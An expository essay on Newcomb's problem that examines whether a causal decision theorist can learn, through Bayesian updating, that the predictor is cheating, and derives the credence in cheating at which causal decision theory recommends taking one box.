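# Can a causal decision theorist learn that Omega is cheating? Bayesian updating on a predictor's reliability

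## Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and the claim that the agent could learn

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars (T) and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars (M) or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, often called Omega, has already predicted the choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Omega is very rarely wrong, and the player knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the payoffs as follows.

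| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents the argument for one-boxing as an appeal to past results. Of the many people who have already played, almost all who took one box left with a million, and almost all who took both left with a thousand. A player who wants money and can choose which group to join should surely join the one-boxers.

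Two-boxers reason from the table instead. Omega has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the player does now can change that. In either column, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing is "dominant", meaning that it does better in every state of the world. The same chapter imagines a friend who has seen inside the box and signals which option is better. She signals "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the player knows what she would recommend without seeing the signal.

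One-boxers often taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich. David Lewis, a two-boxer and one of the founders of causal decision theory, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a million to turn down, because Omega had reserved the riches for people it expected to choose irrationally. The textbook chapter compares this to a choice between two buttons, "blonde" and "dark", where pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark-haired. Almost everybody who presses "blonde" gets rich, yet a dark-haired player gains nothing by pressing it. Lewis still considered the dispute a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently go on treating their wealth as evidence that they chose well. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

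### Two ways to average

Both camps accept that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(AS)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over possible states of the world S, and AS means that A and S both hold. P is the agent's credence, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(S | A) means P(AS) / P(A). Suppose the player thinks Omega is right with probability a, whichever choice the player makes, and values money in proportion to its amount. Then one-boxing is worth aM and two-boxing is worth (1 − a)M + T. At 95% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing is worth $51,000.

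With the usual sums, EDT favours one box even if Omega is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that EDT and CDT disagree once the predictor's estimated reliability, averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + T/M)/2, which is 0.5005 for those sums.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what the agent expects them to bring about. Lewis built his version on what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, sets out the resulting formula:

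U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(AK)

The sum now runs over dependency hypotheses K. Exactly one of them is true, but the agent typically doesn't know which, so it spreads its credence over several. Each hypothesis is weighted by its unconditional probability P(K), not by P(K | A). An act may therefore be strong evidence about which hypothesis is true without this affecting the act's score.

In Newcomb's problem as usually told, only two dependency hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full or that it is empty, whatever the player does. Let p be the player's credence that it is full. One-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + T, so two-boxing is worth T more for every value of p. Neither expression includes the predictor's accuracy.

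It is easy to bring Omega's accuracy back into the causal calculation by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia also tabulates the problem with the states "Omega is right" and "Omega is wrong". With fixed weights of 0.95 and 0.05 on those states, the weighted sum is $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for two, which is EDT's answer. But "Omega is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because the player's own act helps to settle whether it is true. If the box is already full, taking it alone makes Omega right and taking both makes Omega wrong. Lewis avoided the error by allowing only dependency hypotheses into the sum. A CDT agent could therefore learn, and be quite certain, that Omega is right 95% of the time and still have no use for that number in the causal calculation.

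### Graphs, interventions and updating

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, with none between needle and storm. Somebody who sees the needle drop should expect bad weather, unless they pushed it down with a finger. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so cuts the arrows into that variable but leaves the arrows out of it in place.

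Some versions of CDT evaluate an act by intervening on the choice. As Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, they hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever it causally influences. On the usual reading of Newcomb's problem, the player's character and habits of thought cause both the choice and Omega's forecast, and the forecast causes the contents of the box. Intervening on the choice removes the causal link from character to choice, so the probability that the box is full stays at p, and two-boxing wins by T, as before.

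A cheating Omega makes no forecast. It watches the player's hand and fills or empties the box at the last moment by some hidden mechanism. The causal graph now has an arrow from the choice to the box, and an intervention on the choice leaves this arrow in place because the arrow leads out of the choice. In Lewis's terms, there is a third dependency hypothesis, that the box is full if the player takes only that box and empty if the player takes both. Under this hypothesis, one-boxing produces $1,000,000 and two-boxing produces $1,000.

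The name for any arrangement of this kind, in which the actual choice causally settles what the box contains or what counts as the prediction, will be cheating. An honest predictor is one that fixes the boxes beforehand and that the choice itself does not influence. An agent unsure which sort of Omega it faces needs a way to shift its credence as evidence comes in, and Bayes' theorem supplies one. For two rival hypotheses X and Y and a piece of evidence E,

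P(X | E) / P(Y | E) = [P(X) / P(Y)] × [P(E | X) / P(E | Y)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose a coin has a 1% chance of having two heads and is otherwise fair. It lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin would always do this, while a fair coin would do it with probability 1/1,024, so the odds that the coin has two heads go from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a credence of about 91%. The observer should now expect another head, although no toss influences the next.

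Two limits follow from the formula. Evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. A hypothesis that starts with a credence of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence.

### An agent unsure what causes what

Causal decision theory allowed for uncertainty about the causal facts from the start. On 21 May 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker sent David Lewis a short proposal, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He suggested computing expected utility with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would happen" instead of the probability of S given A. He reasoned that an act can be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich" would do something merely to change the evidence. Gallow shows that Stalnaker's formula and Lewis's give the same values when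 it is determinate what would follow from each act.

Stalnaker then discussed what he called mixed cases. A correlation may be partly causal and partly not, with the two parts reinforcing each other or cancelling out, or the agent may not know whether it is causal. In his example, a man deciding whether to smoke thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. One is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The other is that smoking causes cancer. The man has no independent way to check his temperament. Stalnaker held that the man should attend to the probability that he would get cancer if he were to smoke.

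Suppose that smoking adds 1 to the man's utility and cancer subtracts 10, as in the textbook chapter's own smoking example, and that his credence in cancer is 80% given that he smokes and 20% given that he doesn't. If smoking is the cause, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so he loses 5 by smoking. If the gene is the cause, his risk is the same either way and he gains 1. With half his credence on each explanation, the expected effect of smoking is ½(−5) + ½(1) = −2, so CDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking only if his credence in the causal explanation is below one in six. EDT assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining whichever explanation he believes, because the conditional probabilities are the same on both.

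So a causal decision theorist can act differently after revising its beliefs about the causal structure, without changing its decision rule. Causal decision theory already allows this.

In the letter, Stalnaker also put a condition on his view that the dominant choice was the only rational one, adding in brackets "assuming there is no backwards causation in the case". Lewis's 1979 paper makes the condition more general by defining the problem as one in which nothing the player does now has any effect on whether the million is there. Forecasting in advance is one good way to secure that independence, though Lewis allowed in a footnote that it is perhaps not infallible, and pointed to his work on time travel. The "prediction" could also come during the choice or after it, as long as the choice has no influence on it. By this standard, a player who thinks Omega is cheating believes they are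 playing a different game, so their choice is not a deviant answer to Newcomb's problem.

Stalnaker also said that conditional probability is the right tool for revising beliefs, though the wrong one for evaluating acts. A rational player who has taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, but should have bet on finding it if they had taken only one. He added that this is no reason to regret the choice, since choosing otherwise would have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts. The causal decision theorist in the letter can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about the box without counting that evidence in favour of the act.

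### The dispute

In January 2020 Stuart Armstrong argued online that a CDT agent can never learn that Omega is good at predicting it, though it can easily believe that Omega predicts everyone else perfectly. He illustrated this with a repeated game in which the agent incurs a small penalty each time Omega matches its choice. The agent evaluates its options as though Omega's prediction were independent of them, whatever it thinks that prediction is. It always sees a decent chance of outwitting Omega, so it keeps playing and losing.

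A commenter called Dagon was unconvinced, replying that a CDT agent could notice the outcomes and apply Bayes' theorem to its chances of tricking Omega as well as any other agent could. If it assumes that Omega cheats by altering the result after the choice, it will reach the right answer. Similarly, in stories about mind-reading, the agent should recognise that its intention causes the outcome and, to the extent that it controls its intention, form the profitable one. Dagon thought that the examples that make CDT look bad all involve an agent that has a bad causal model and, for no clear reason, never revises it. If the agent can't learn, Dagon argued, then either it is a straw man or the thing it fails to learn can't be true. Dagon also asked whether CDT obliges an agent to believe that its will is free of all prior causes. Another commenter answered that, on the more charitable reading,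 it does not. The agent evaluates its acts as if something outside the world had set them because it thinks this is the rational way to choose, but it need not believe that anything outside the world actually sets them.

Part of Dagon's reply is plainly correct, since Stalnaker's smoker does more or less what Dagon describes. But Dagon treats three questions as one: whether the agent can come to believe that Omega cheats, whether believing it would change what the agent does, and whether the belief is true.

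To learn that Omega is cheating, the agent must begin with some credence in cheating, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a credence of zero. Lewis's version of causal decision theory accommodates this. According to Rabinowicz, its formula for U(A) needs an agent that is never absolutely certain that a given act and dependency hypothesis won't occur together, and Lewis thought such certainty objectionable anyway, as a resolve never to change one's mind. The agent also needs evidence. In some tellings, including Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, Omega never plays with the same person twice, so the player can learn only from other people's games. That evidence must also be more probable if Omega cheats than if it is an honest and very good predictor, which is not guaranteed.

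"Omega almost always gets me right" and "my choice determines what is in the box" can both sound like the discovery that one can't trick Omega, but only the second belief involves credence in a dependency hypothesis under which one-boxing pays better. A player who holds the first and firmly rejects the second is Stalnaker's two-boxer, who takes both boxes and bets on finding a thousand dollars. With enough credence in cheating, one-boxing ranks higher, and the threshold can be calculated. The same distinction applies to Dagon's point about intention. Forming a different intention helps causally only if the player chooses it while the box's contents can still be affected. If Omega read the player's intention an hour ago and then sealed the box, a decision made now can't change what is inside.

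In the standard problem, the belief that Omega cheats is false by stipulation, because Omega makes its prediction, fixes the contents of the boxes and then leaves them alone. Rabinowicz notes that Lewis thought decision theory should advise agents on the basis of the beliefs they actually have, rational or not. On that view, CDT recommends taking one box to a player who has wrongly become convinced that Omega cheats. If Omega predicted that choice, the player gets the million by following CDT, but is wrong about why the money was there.

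## Learning how accurate the predictor is

Armstrong's claim that a CDT agent can never learn that Omega is good at predicting it is easy to check against Bayes' theorem. Suppose the agent starts with no idea what Omega's accuracy a is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If each prediction succeeds or fails independently of the others, Omega gets n in a row right with probability aⁿ. Multiplying the flat prior by aⁿ, and rescaling so that the total credence is 1, gives a density of (n + 1)aⁿ over the possible accuracies. The agent's credence that the next prediction will also be right is the average accuracy under that density:

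P(next right | n right) = ∫₀¹ a · (n + 1)aⁿ da = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Under a uniform prior over the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its next prediction is correct is 1/2 before any evidence. It rises to 2/3 after one success and to 101/102, or about 0.99, after 100 successes with no misses. In general, after k successes in n games, the probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so 95 successes in 100 games give about 0.94.

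This calculation doesn't use a decision rule. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates beliefs from decision rules by giving each agent one variable for its subjective model of the world and another for the decision theory it follows. Evidence changes the model, and the agent then applies its decision theory to the model to choose an act. A CDT agent and an EDT agent who have watched the same hundred games can therefore agree that Omega is 99% accurate and still choose differently. Armstrong can be right at most about how the agent uses this accuracy estimate.

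A single tally can mislead, though. Suppose 99 players in 100 take both boxes and Omega leaves the opaque box empty every time. Omega is right 99% of the time but has never identified a one-boxer. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) traces this difficulty to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who pointed out in 1975 that a high overall success rate does not fix the success rate given each choice, which is what EDT needs. Neal stipulates that the two rates are equal, but a learner can't assume this and has to keep a separate tally for each choice. After 100 correctly predicted two-boxers and no one-boxers, an agent that treats the rates as separate unknowns estimates Omega's accuracy at 0.99 for two-boxers and still at 0.5 for one-boxers. From here on, a stands for both rates.

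The agent also has to decide whether other people's results apply to it. Neal's version of the problem requires that, given their choice, nothing players know about themselves should change the accuracy they expect. This is easier to believe of a very good predictor. At 90% accuracy, a player might suspect that they belong to an unusual tenth of the population whom Omega gets wrong, but at 99.99% this is far-fetched. Neal illustrates how the requirement can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so she should not expect a million from taking it alone.

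### Why the number drops out

Suppose none of these worries applies, and the agent, believing Omega to be 99% accurate, has to choose. It knows its own habits fairly well and is 90% sure that it will take both boxes. The opaque box is full if Omega predicted one-boxing, which could be a correct prediction about an agent that one-boxes or a mistake about an agent that two-boxes:

p = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108

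Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $108,000 and two-boxing $109,000. The predictor's accuracy affects both values through p, but p cancels when the agent compares them. Two-boxing stays ahead by T whether the agent bases p on a hundred games or none, and however sure it is of its own next move. The same holds if the agent spreads its credence over many possible accuracies, since that only changes the value of p. The table shows both acts' values under CDT and EDT for the agent that is 90% sure it will two-box, as its estimate of Omega's accuracy rises.

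| Accuracy a | Credence p that the box is full | CDT, one box | CDT, both boxes | EDT, one box | EDT, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | $180,000 | $181,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Learning that Omega is accurate is bad news for a CDT agent, which can do nothing about it at this stage. The news gets worse as the agent becomes surer that it will take both boxes. Once it is certain, p falls to 0.01 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, the same figure that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives for a causal decision theorist facing a 99% predictor. If the agent became certain of one-boxing instead, p would rise to 0.99, and two-boxing would still be worth more, at $991,000 compared with $990,000. Lewis accepted all this and held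 that one should take the thousand "no matter how reliable" the predictive process is.

The cancellation assumes that the act has no effect on the box's contents. A long record of successful predictions may lead the agent to doubt this, most obviously by making it suspect that Omega cheats. The record may also make the agent wonder whether it is a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers an Omega that predicts by simulating the player. An agent that gives equal credence to being the real player and being the simulation should value one-boxing at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing, because if it is the simulation, one-boxing fills the box. This calculation assumes that a simulated player would care about the real player's winnings. Omega is not cheating in this case,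 since the real player's choice still has no influence on the contents.

Accuracy can re-enter the causal calculation this way, but the choice depends on what the player believes about how Omega makes its predictions. A predictor that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, simulate the player on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the player's credence in being a simulation is then 1/4 or 1/3, depending on a disputed question about how to count copies. Either credence is more than enough to justify one-boxing. But an Omega that reached 75% by studying school records would give the player no reason to suspect they were a simulation, so the player would take both boxes.

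### The threshold of 0.5005

EDT uses the predictor's accuracy alone and recommends one-boxing whenever it exceeds 0.5005. Readers of *Scientific American* had found this threshold several years before Lewis published it. Martin Gardner's column on the puzzle in July 1973 drew so many letters that Nozick agreed to go through them, and his response appeared in 1974 in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest recommended cheating or rejected the problem in some way. Many of the one-boxers had calculated the cutoff as 0.5005 and saw no further difficulty. Nozick observed that this figure assumes that utility is proportional to money. The threshold also depends on the prizes, and rises to 0.55 if the opaque box holds only ten times as much as the transparent one.

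An EDT agent with the flat prior starts by taking both boxes, because at an accuracy of 1/2 the only difference in expected value is the extra $1,000. A single correct prediction raises its estimate to 2/3, which makes one box worth about $667,000 and two boxes about $334,000, so it switches to one box. Small differences in the record can still change its choice later. After 1,000 games, it would take both boxes if 500 predictions had been correct, but one box if 501 had. No such record would change the choice of a CDT agent that is sure the contents don't depend on its act.

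People probably fall somewhere in between. Nozick (1969) assumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts this and describes an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), who gave 40 people a Newcomb problem with 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other. They told participants that a computer program had been making the predictions, and that 92% of those who took only the uncertain box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth 230 points and taking both is worth 62.5. Of the participants, 65% took one box. The program did not exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so the result is weak evidence about how people choose when they think carefully. Still, it suggests that many people treat a track record as a reason to choose what the winners chose.

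Many of Nozick's correspondents held that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which they aren't in Newcomb's problem. Nozick disagreed, and answered with the example of a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of the two carried a gene that kills in middle age and also brings a scholarly temperament. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing academia would show he probably has the gene, so he picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice affects only the son's estimate of who his father is, since his father's identity was settled long ago.

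He was careful about how much this proves. He wrote that anyone who produces a clear parallel case must also explain why the original case is less clear, and that the explanation must not be something that might justify a different decision in the original. He put the same burden on one-boxers who called the problem equivalent to a game in which the player moves first and openly. The example does show that even exact knowledge of a correlation isn't always a reason to act on it.

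More knowledge can also remove EDT's reason for one-boxing. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into two categories. In the larger, which contains 80% of the population, 5% of people take one box, and in the smaller, 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and, with probability 0.139, for each person in the larger, which makes it 77% accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. A player who knows only the 77% figure faces a real Newcomb problem, but one who knows the whole scheme and knows that they belong to the smaller category can be sure that the million is there whatever they choose, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes.

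### Bets and commitments

A CDT agent can nonetheless profit from knowing how accurate Omega is if it gets to make another decision, such as a bet after its choice. Stalnaker held that a player who has taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, and the learned accuracy determines how much to pay for that bet. At a = 0.99, an agent that has taken both boxes should pay up to $99 for a ticket worth $100 if the opaque box is empty. If it had taken one box, it should pay no more than $1. An agent with no evidence about Omega would pay $50 in either case. Someone could therefore test whether a CDT agent can learn that Omega predicts it well by offering it these tickets and seeing how much it pays.

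A bet that the agent makes before choosing can affect the choice if its payout depends on the act. A ticket that pays if the box is empty makes no difference, because it pays the same whichever act follows. But if a ticket pays a sum S when Omega is right, the act helps to settle whether it wins. One-boxing wins it if the box is full, and two-boxing wins it if the box is empty. The probability p therefore no longer cancels, and one-boxing comes out ahead if S(2p − 1) is greater than T.

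The larger opportunity comes before Omega makes its prediction. Suppose the agent can bind itself to take one box, and Omega will take this into account. The commitment is then a cause of the prediction, and CDT counts its effects like any others. Bound, the agent expects aM. Unbound, it expects to take both boxes and receive (1 − a)M + T. The commitment is therefore worth

aM − [(1 − a)M + T] = (2a − 1)M − T

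At a = 0.99, committing to one-box is worth $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000, so a CDT agent should pay up to that amount to bind itself before the prediction. The commitment has positive value whenever a exceeds 0.5005, a threshold the agent applies before the prediction but ignores afterwards. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to the commitment's value.

This assumes that Omega predicts players who have bound themselves as well as it predicted the players in the record, and that the commitment holds. Some of Gardner's correspondents said that if the predictor were still observing them when they began to think about the problem, they would do their best to decide on one box, and a few added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. Under CDT, an agent that is free to drop its resolution should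 do so as soon as the boxes are in front of it.

EDT agents can need commitments too. In a variant with two transparent boxes, Omega puts in the million only if it predicts that the player will leave the thousand behind after seeing the million. Because the player can see inside, the choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and both CDT and EDT recommend taking everything. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate that either type of agent can expect about $11,000 with a 99% accurate predictor, or $990,010 if it first commits to taking only the million whenever it is there. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the million is missing and the agent is free to take the thousand.

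Omega's method determines what counts as "before the prediction". Cooper and colleagues give the example of a prediction from the player's DNA at birth. At any time after birth, CDT still recommends two-boxing, because nothing the player does can change the DNA. Similarly, if Omega scanned the player last year and is only now writing down its forecast, a commitment made this morning is too late to affect the forecast.

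A computer program could bind itself by rewriting its own code. One defence of CDT is therefore that the theory needs no repair, because an agent that can modify itself will see Newcomb problems coming and turn itself into a one-boxer in time. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, agree with part of this. They imagine a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that guarantees cooperation, because both resulting agents will inherit it. After the copying, it recommends against the same rewrite, because changing one copy has no effect on the other.

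In general, they argue, a CDT agent that can modify itself will become one that does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the modification and badly in those already under way. Their example of a problem already under way involves a blackmailer who has a copy of the agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release the virus only if confident of being paid. A patch that made the agent refuse to pay would protect it, since the blackmailer could foresee the patch from the old code and would hold back. But the agent's decision about the patch has no causal influence on a forecast made from the old code, so a CDT agent rejects the patch. Depending on how one draws the causal graph, the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

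A defender of CDT can answer that the agent is right on each occasion, because committing early causes a better prediction, while committing later has no effect and so isn't worth paying for. Critics complain that how well the agent does then depends on whether it happened to think about Omega before Omega had finished studying it. This timing also determines whether learning about Omega's accuracy can help a CDT agent. An agent that learns of it early enough can use the discovery to win nearly a million dollars, or pay to stay out of a later game that it expects to lose, but an agent that first hears of Omega when the boxes are already on the table can only place its bets.

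### Playing again

An agent has to play more than once to learn from its own results, and repeated play changes the decision problem. If Omega learns from past play, the agent's choice in one game can affect what Omega puts in the box in the next, and CDT takes that effect into account. Neal's conditions exclude any motive to influence future predictions, which probably means that nobody can play twice.

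The simplest such Omega always expects the player to repeat their last choice. Taking one box gives up T in this round but fills the next round's box, which is worth M. A CDT agent that knows this will take one box in every round except the last, when there is no next box to fill. Over ten rounds, with the first box full, it collects $10,001,000. An agent that took both boxes every time would collect $1,010,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability that the current choice will determine the contents of a later box is greater than T/M, or one in a thousand. The agent therefore doesn't need to be certain that the game will continue or that Omega works this way.

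Omega mispredicts this agent only in the final round, so over 100 rounds it is 99% accurate. It achieves this with a simple rule and no insight into the agent's mind. By the end, the agent has excellent evidence that Omega predicts it well, but it one-boxes in round 40 because of how that choice affects the box in round 41.

An Omega that reasons from the agent's incentives is much harder to influence. It knows that a CDT agent will take both boxes in the last round, whatever has happened before, so it leaves the opaque box empty. One-boxing in the second-to-last round then brings no later benefit, so the agent takes both boxes there as well. Omega predicts this too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agent ends up with $10,000 from ten games. This argument works only if there is a last round that both sides know about and Omega is confident that the agent will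 reason this way throughout.

Backward induction cannot start without a known last round. Schmidt-Petri's *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) builds on Lewis's treatment of the two problems as one, in which one-boxing corresponds to cooperation, and applies results from game theory. On this account, one should take both boxes in a single game and one box if the game repeats indefinitely. Schmidt-Petri thinks that Nozick's story is ambiguous between the two, which would explain why both answers seem plausible. In the story, the predictor has often been right about this player before, though in other situations. The paper also explains Omega's success by the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma, since two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike, making a correct prediction unsurprising.

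That explanation requires Omega to have something at stake, as a fellow prisoner does, but Omega usually has nothing at stake in the problem as told. The advice to one-box in indefinite play is also too general. Cooperation is worthwhile in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the other player responds to it, but two players who always defect are also making best responses to each other. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality*, which offers its own account of the repeated Newcomb problem, argues that practical deliberation should rank the decision situations an agent might face later as better or worse. An agent who deliberates this way could one-box today to face a full box tomorrow, provided today's choice has some influence on tomorrow's box. If Omega predicts from DNA, today's choice has no such influence, and a CDT agent could play a thousand times, take both boxes every time, and correctly expect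 to find the opaque one empty.

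## How much suspicion of cheating makes a causal decision theorist take one box

A CDT agent that takes both boxes a thousand times in a row must be nearly certain that its choices don't affect what is in them. It can't get that certainty from Omega's record, because several different mechanisms would produce the same record. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) went through these mechanisms and argued that the sensible choice depends on which one is operating.

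In one of Mackie's cases, the predictor always puts the money in the closed box, which has a hidden trapdoor. If the player goes for the open box too, the money drops out. Nobody disputes that this player should take one box, since taking both loses the money. Nobody disputes it either when the predictor learns from each round of a repeated game, or when the choice causes the prediction backwards in time.

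In other cases the choice has no effect on what is in the box. The predictor may have been extraordinarily lucky, or may be an excellent judge of character. He may also be a hypnotist who decides whether to fill the box and then makes the player choose to match. The hypnotist's "predictions" are perfect, but the prediction causes the choice, so a player who could break free of the hypnosis should take both boxes. Mackie concluded that the game as usually described can't occur.

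### Routes from the choice to the box

A CDT agent needs to know whether the present choice affects the box's contents under each mechanism. The order of events is a poor guide to this, as Lewis and, more recently, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, have pointed out. An honest Omega could write down its forecast, wait for the player to choose, and then fill the box according to the forecast. A cheating Omega could fill the box first and use the trapdoor to change the contents after the player chooses.

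Most defenders of two-boxing assume that a common cause explains Omega's success. In Simon Burgess's version, Omega scans the player's brain and finds a state that causes both the forecast and the later choice. Ellery Eells said he could think of no other kind of causal explanation. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects that the player might have a change of mind between the scanned state and the decision. If the relevant brain state is instead the decision itself, Omega couldn't have acted on it earlier without backward causation. This would be a serious problem for a predictor that is never wrong, but Slezak's Omega is right 95% of the time. A brain state from an hour earlier could plausibly predict a decision that well, with changes of mind accounting for the other 5%.

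Backward causation is harder to assess. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, revive Michael Dummett's 1954 example of a man who finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. After months of this, having searched for an ordinary explanation and found none, he keeps saying it so that nobody will have sent him a bill the day before. Dummett thought this would be rational. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes it a Newcomb problem, because whatever the envelope contains, the man saves tuppence by keeping quiet. But if the word really does keep bills away, paying is also rational under CDT.

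This doesn't require him to change the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) distinguishes changing the past, which would make it different from what it was, from influencing it, which would help make it what it was. One-boxing would be part of the reason Omega filled the box yesterday, but it would not turn an empty box into a full one.

Many philosophers have thought even this impossible. Hume defined a cause as coming before its effect. In 1956 Max Black argued that, once the supposed effect has happened, somebody could always step in and prevent the supposed cause. One reply in the encyclopedia is that even if people prevent the cause on some occasions, it may still have an influence when nobody interferes. An agent could find Black's argument persuasive without being certain that it is right.

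A predictor that sees the future is a disputed case. Nozick allowed in 1969 that a player who believes Omega works this way should take one box. Mackie regarded it as an extreme form of backward causation, in which the choice causes the earlier prediction and the prediction causes what is in the box. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, agrees that the player should take one box but denies that the choice causes the prediction. He argues that the choice makes a proposition about the future true, and God knows it because God knows all true propositions. On this view, the link between the choice and the proposition is semantic. This is awkward for a CDT agent, whose rule counts only causal dependence, though whether this kind of dependence should be called causation is also disputed.

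Leslie (1991) says there would be no paradox if the player knew that one-boxing caused the prediction and that the prediction caused the money to be there. A causal decision theorist doesn't need to know this to take one box, because far less than knowledge is enough.

### Deriving the threshold

Let q be the agent's credence that Omega is a perfect cheat, by whatever route, so that the box is full if the agent takes only that box and empty if it takes both. With the remaining credence, 1 − q, the agent thinks the contents don't depend on its choice, and in that case it thinks the box is full with probability p. Lewis's formula then gives

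U(one box) = qM + (1 − q)pM

U(both boxes) = qT + (1 − q)(pM + T) = (1 − q)pM + T

The terms in p are the same on both lines, so they cancel:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = qM − T

One-boxing is better when q, the agent's credence in cheating, is greater than T/M, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. The agent in the previous section thought Omega was 99% accurate and was 90% sure of taking both boxes, so p was 0.108. If its credence in cheating is 0.0005, taking one box is worth $108,446 and taking both is worth $108,946. If its credence is 0.002, taking one box is worth $109,784 and taking both is worth $108,784.

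The threshold is low because the stakes are uneven. One-boxing loses $1,000 if Omega is honest, while two-boxing loses $999,000 if Omega is cheating. The same calculation applies to Dummett's envelopes. If his bills averaged a pound per envelope (240 pence in 1954), then two pence was worth paying once his credence that the word worked was above 1 in 120.

The agent doesn't have to know how Omega cheats. A credence of 0.0005 in a trapdoor, 0.0004 in a confederate behind the curtain and 0.0002 in backward causation add up to 0.0011, which is enough for taking one box, although none of the three would be enough alone. Any credence q′ that Omega secretly rewards people who take both boxes has to be subtracted, so the difference becomes (q − q′)M − T. Someone who had never seen Omega play might have no reason to think either trick more likely, and would then take both boxes however suspicious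 they were. A long record of correct predictions nearly rules out the reverse trick, but how far it raises q depends on how accurately an honest Omega would have predicted.

Slezak would object to letting the player suspect cheating at all. In a 2004 paper, McKay thought that Omega's extraordinary reliability might lead a player to believe in "some very cleverly arranged cheating". Slezak replies that McKay is not at liberty to retell the story in a way that removes the puzzle. That is a fair point about the puzzle, but stipulating that Omega is honest doesn't determine what the player believes. CDT recommends both boxes only if the player is at least 99.9% sure that the stipulation is true, and few people would be that sure of anything a stranger told them.

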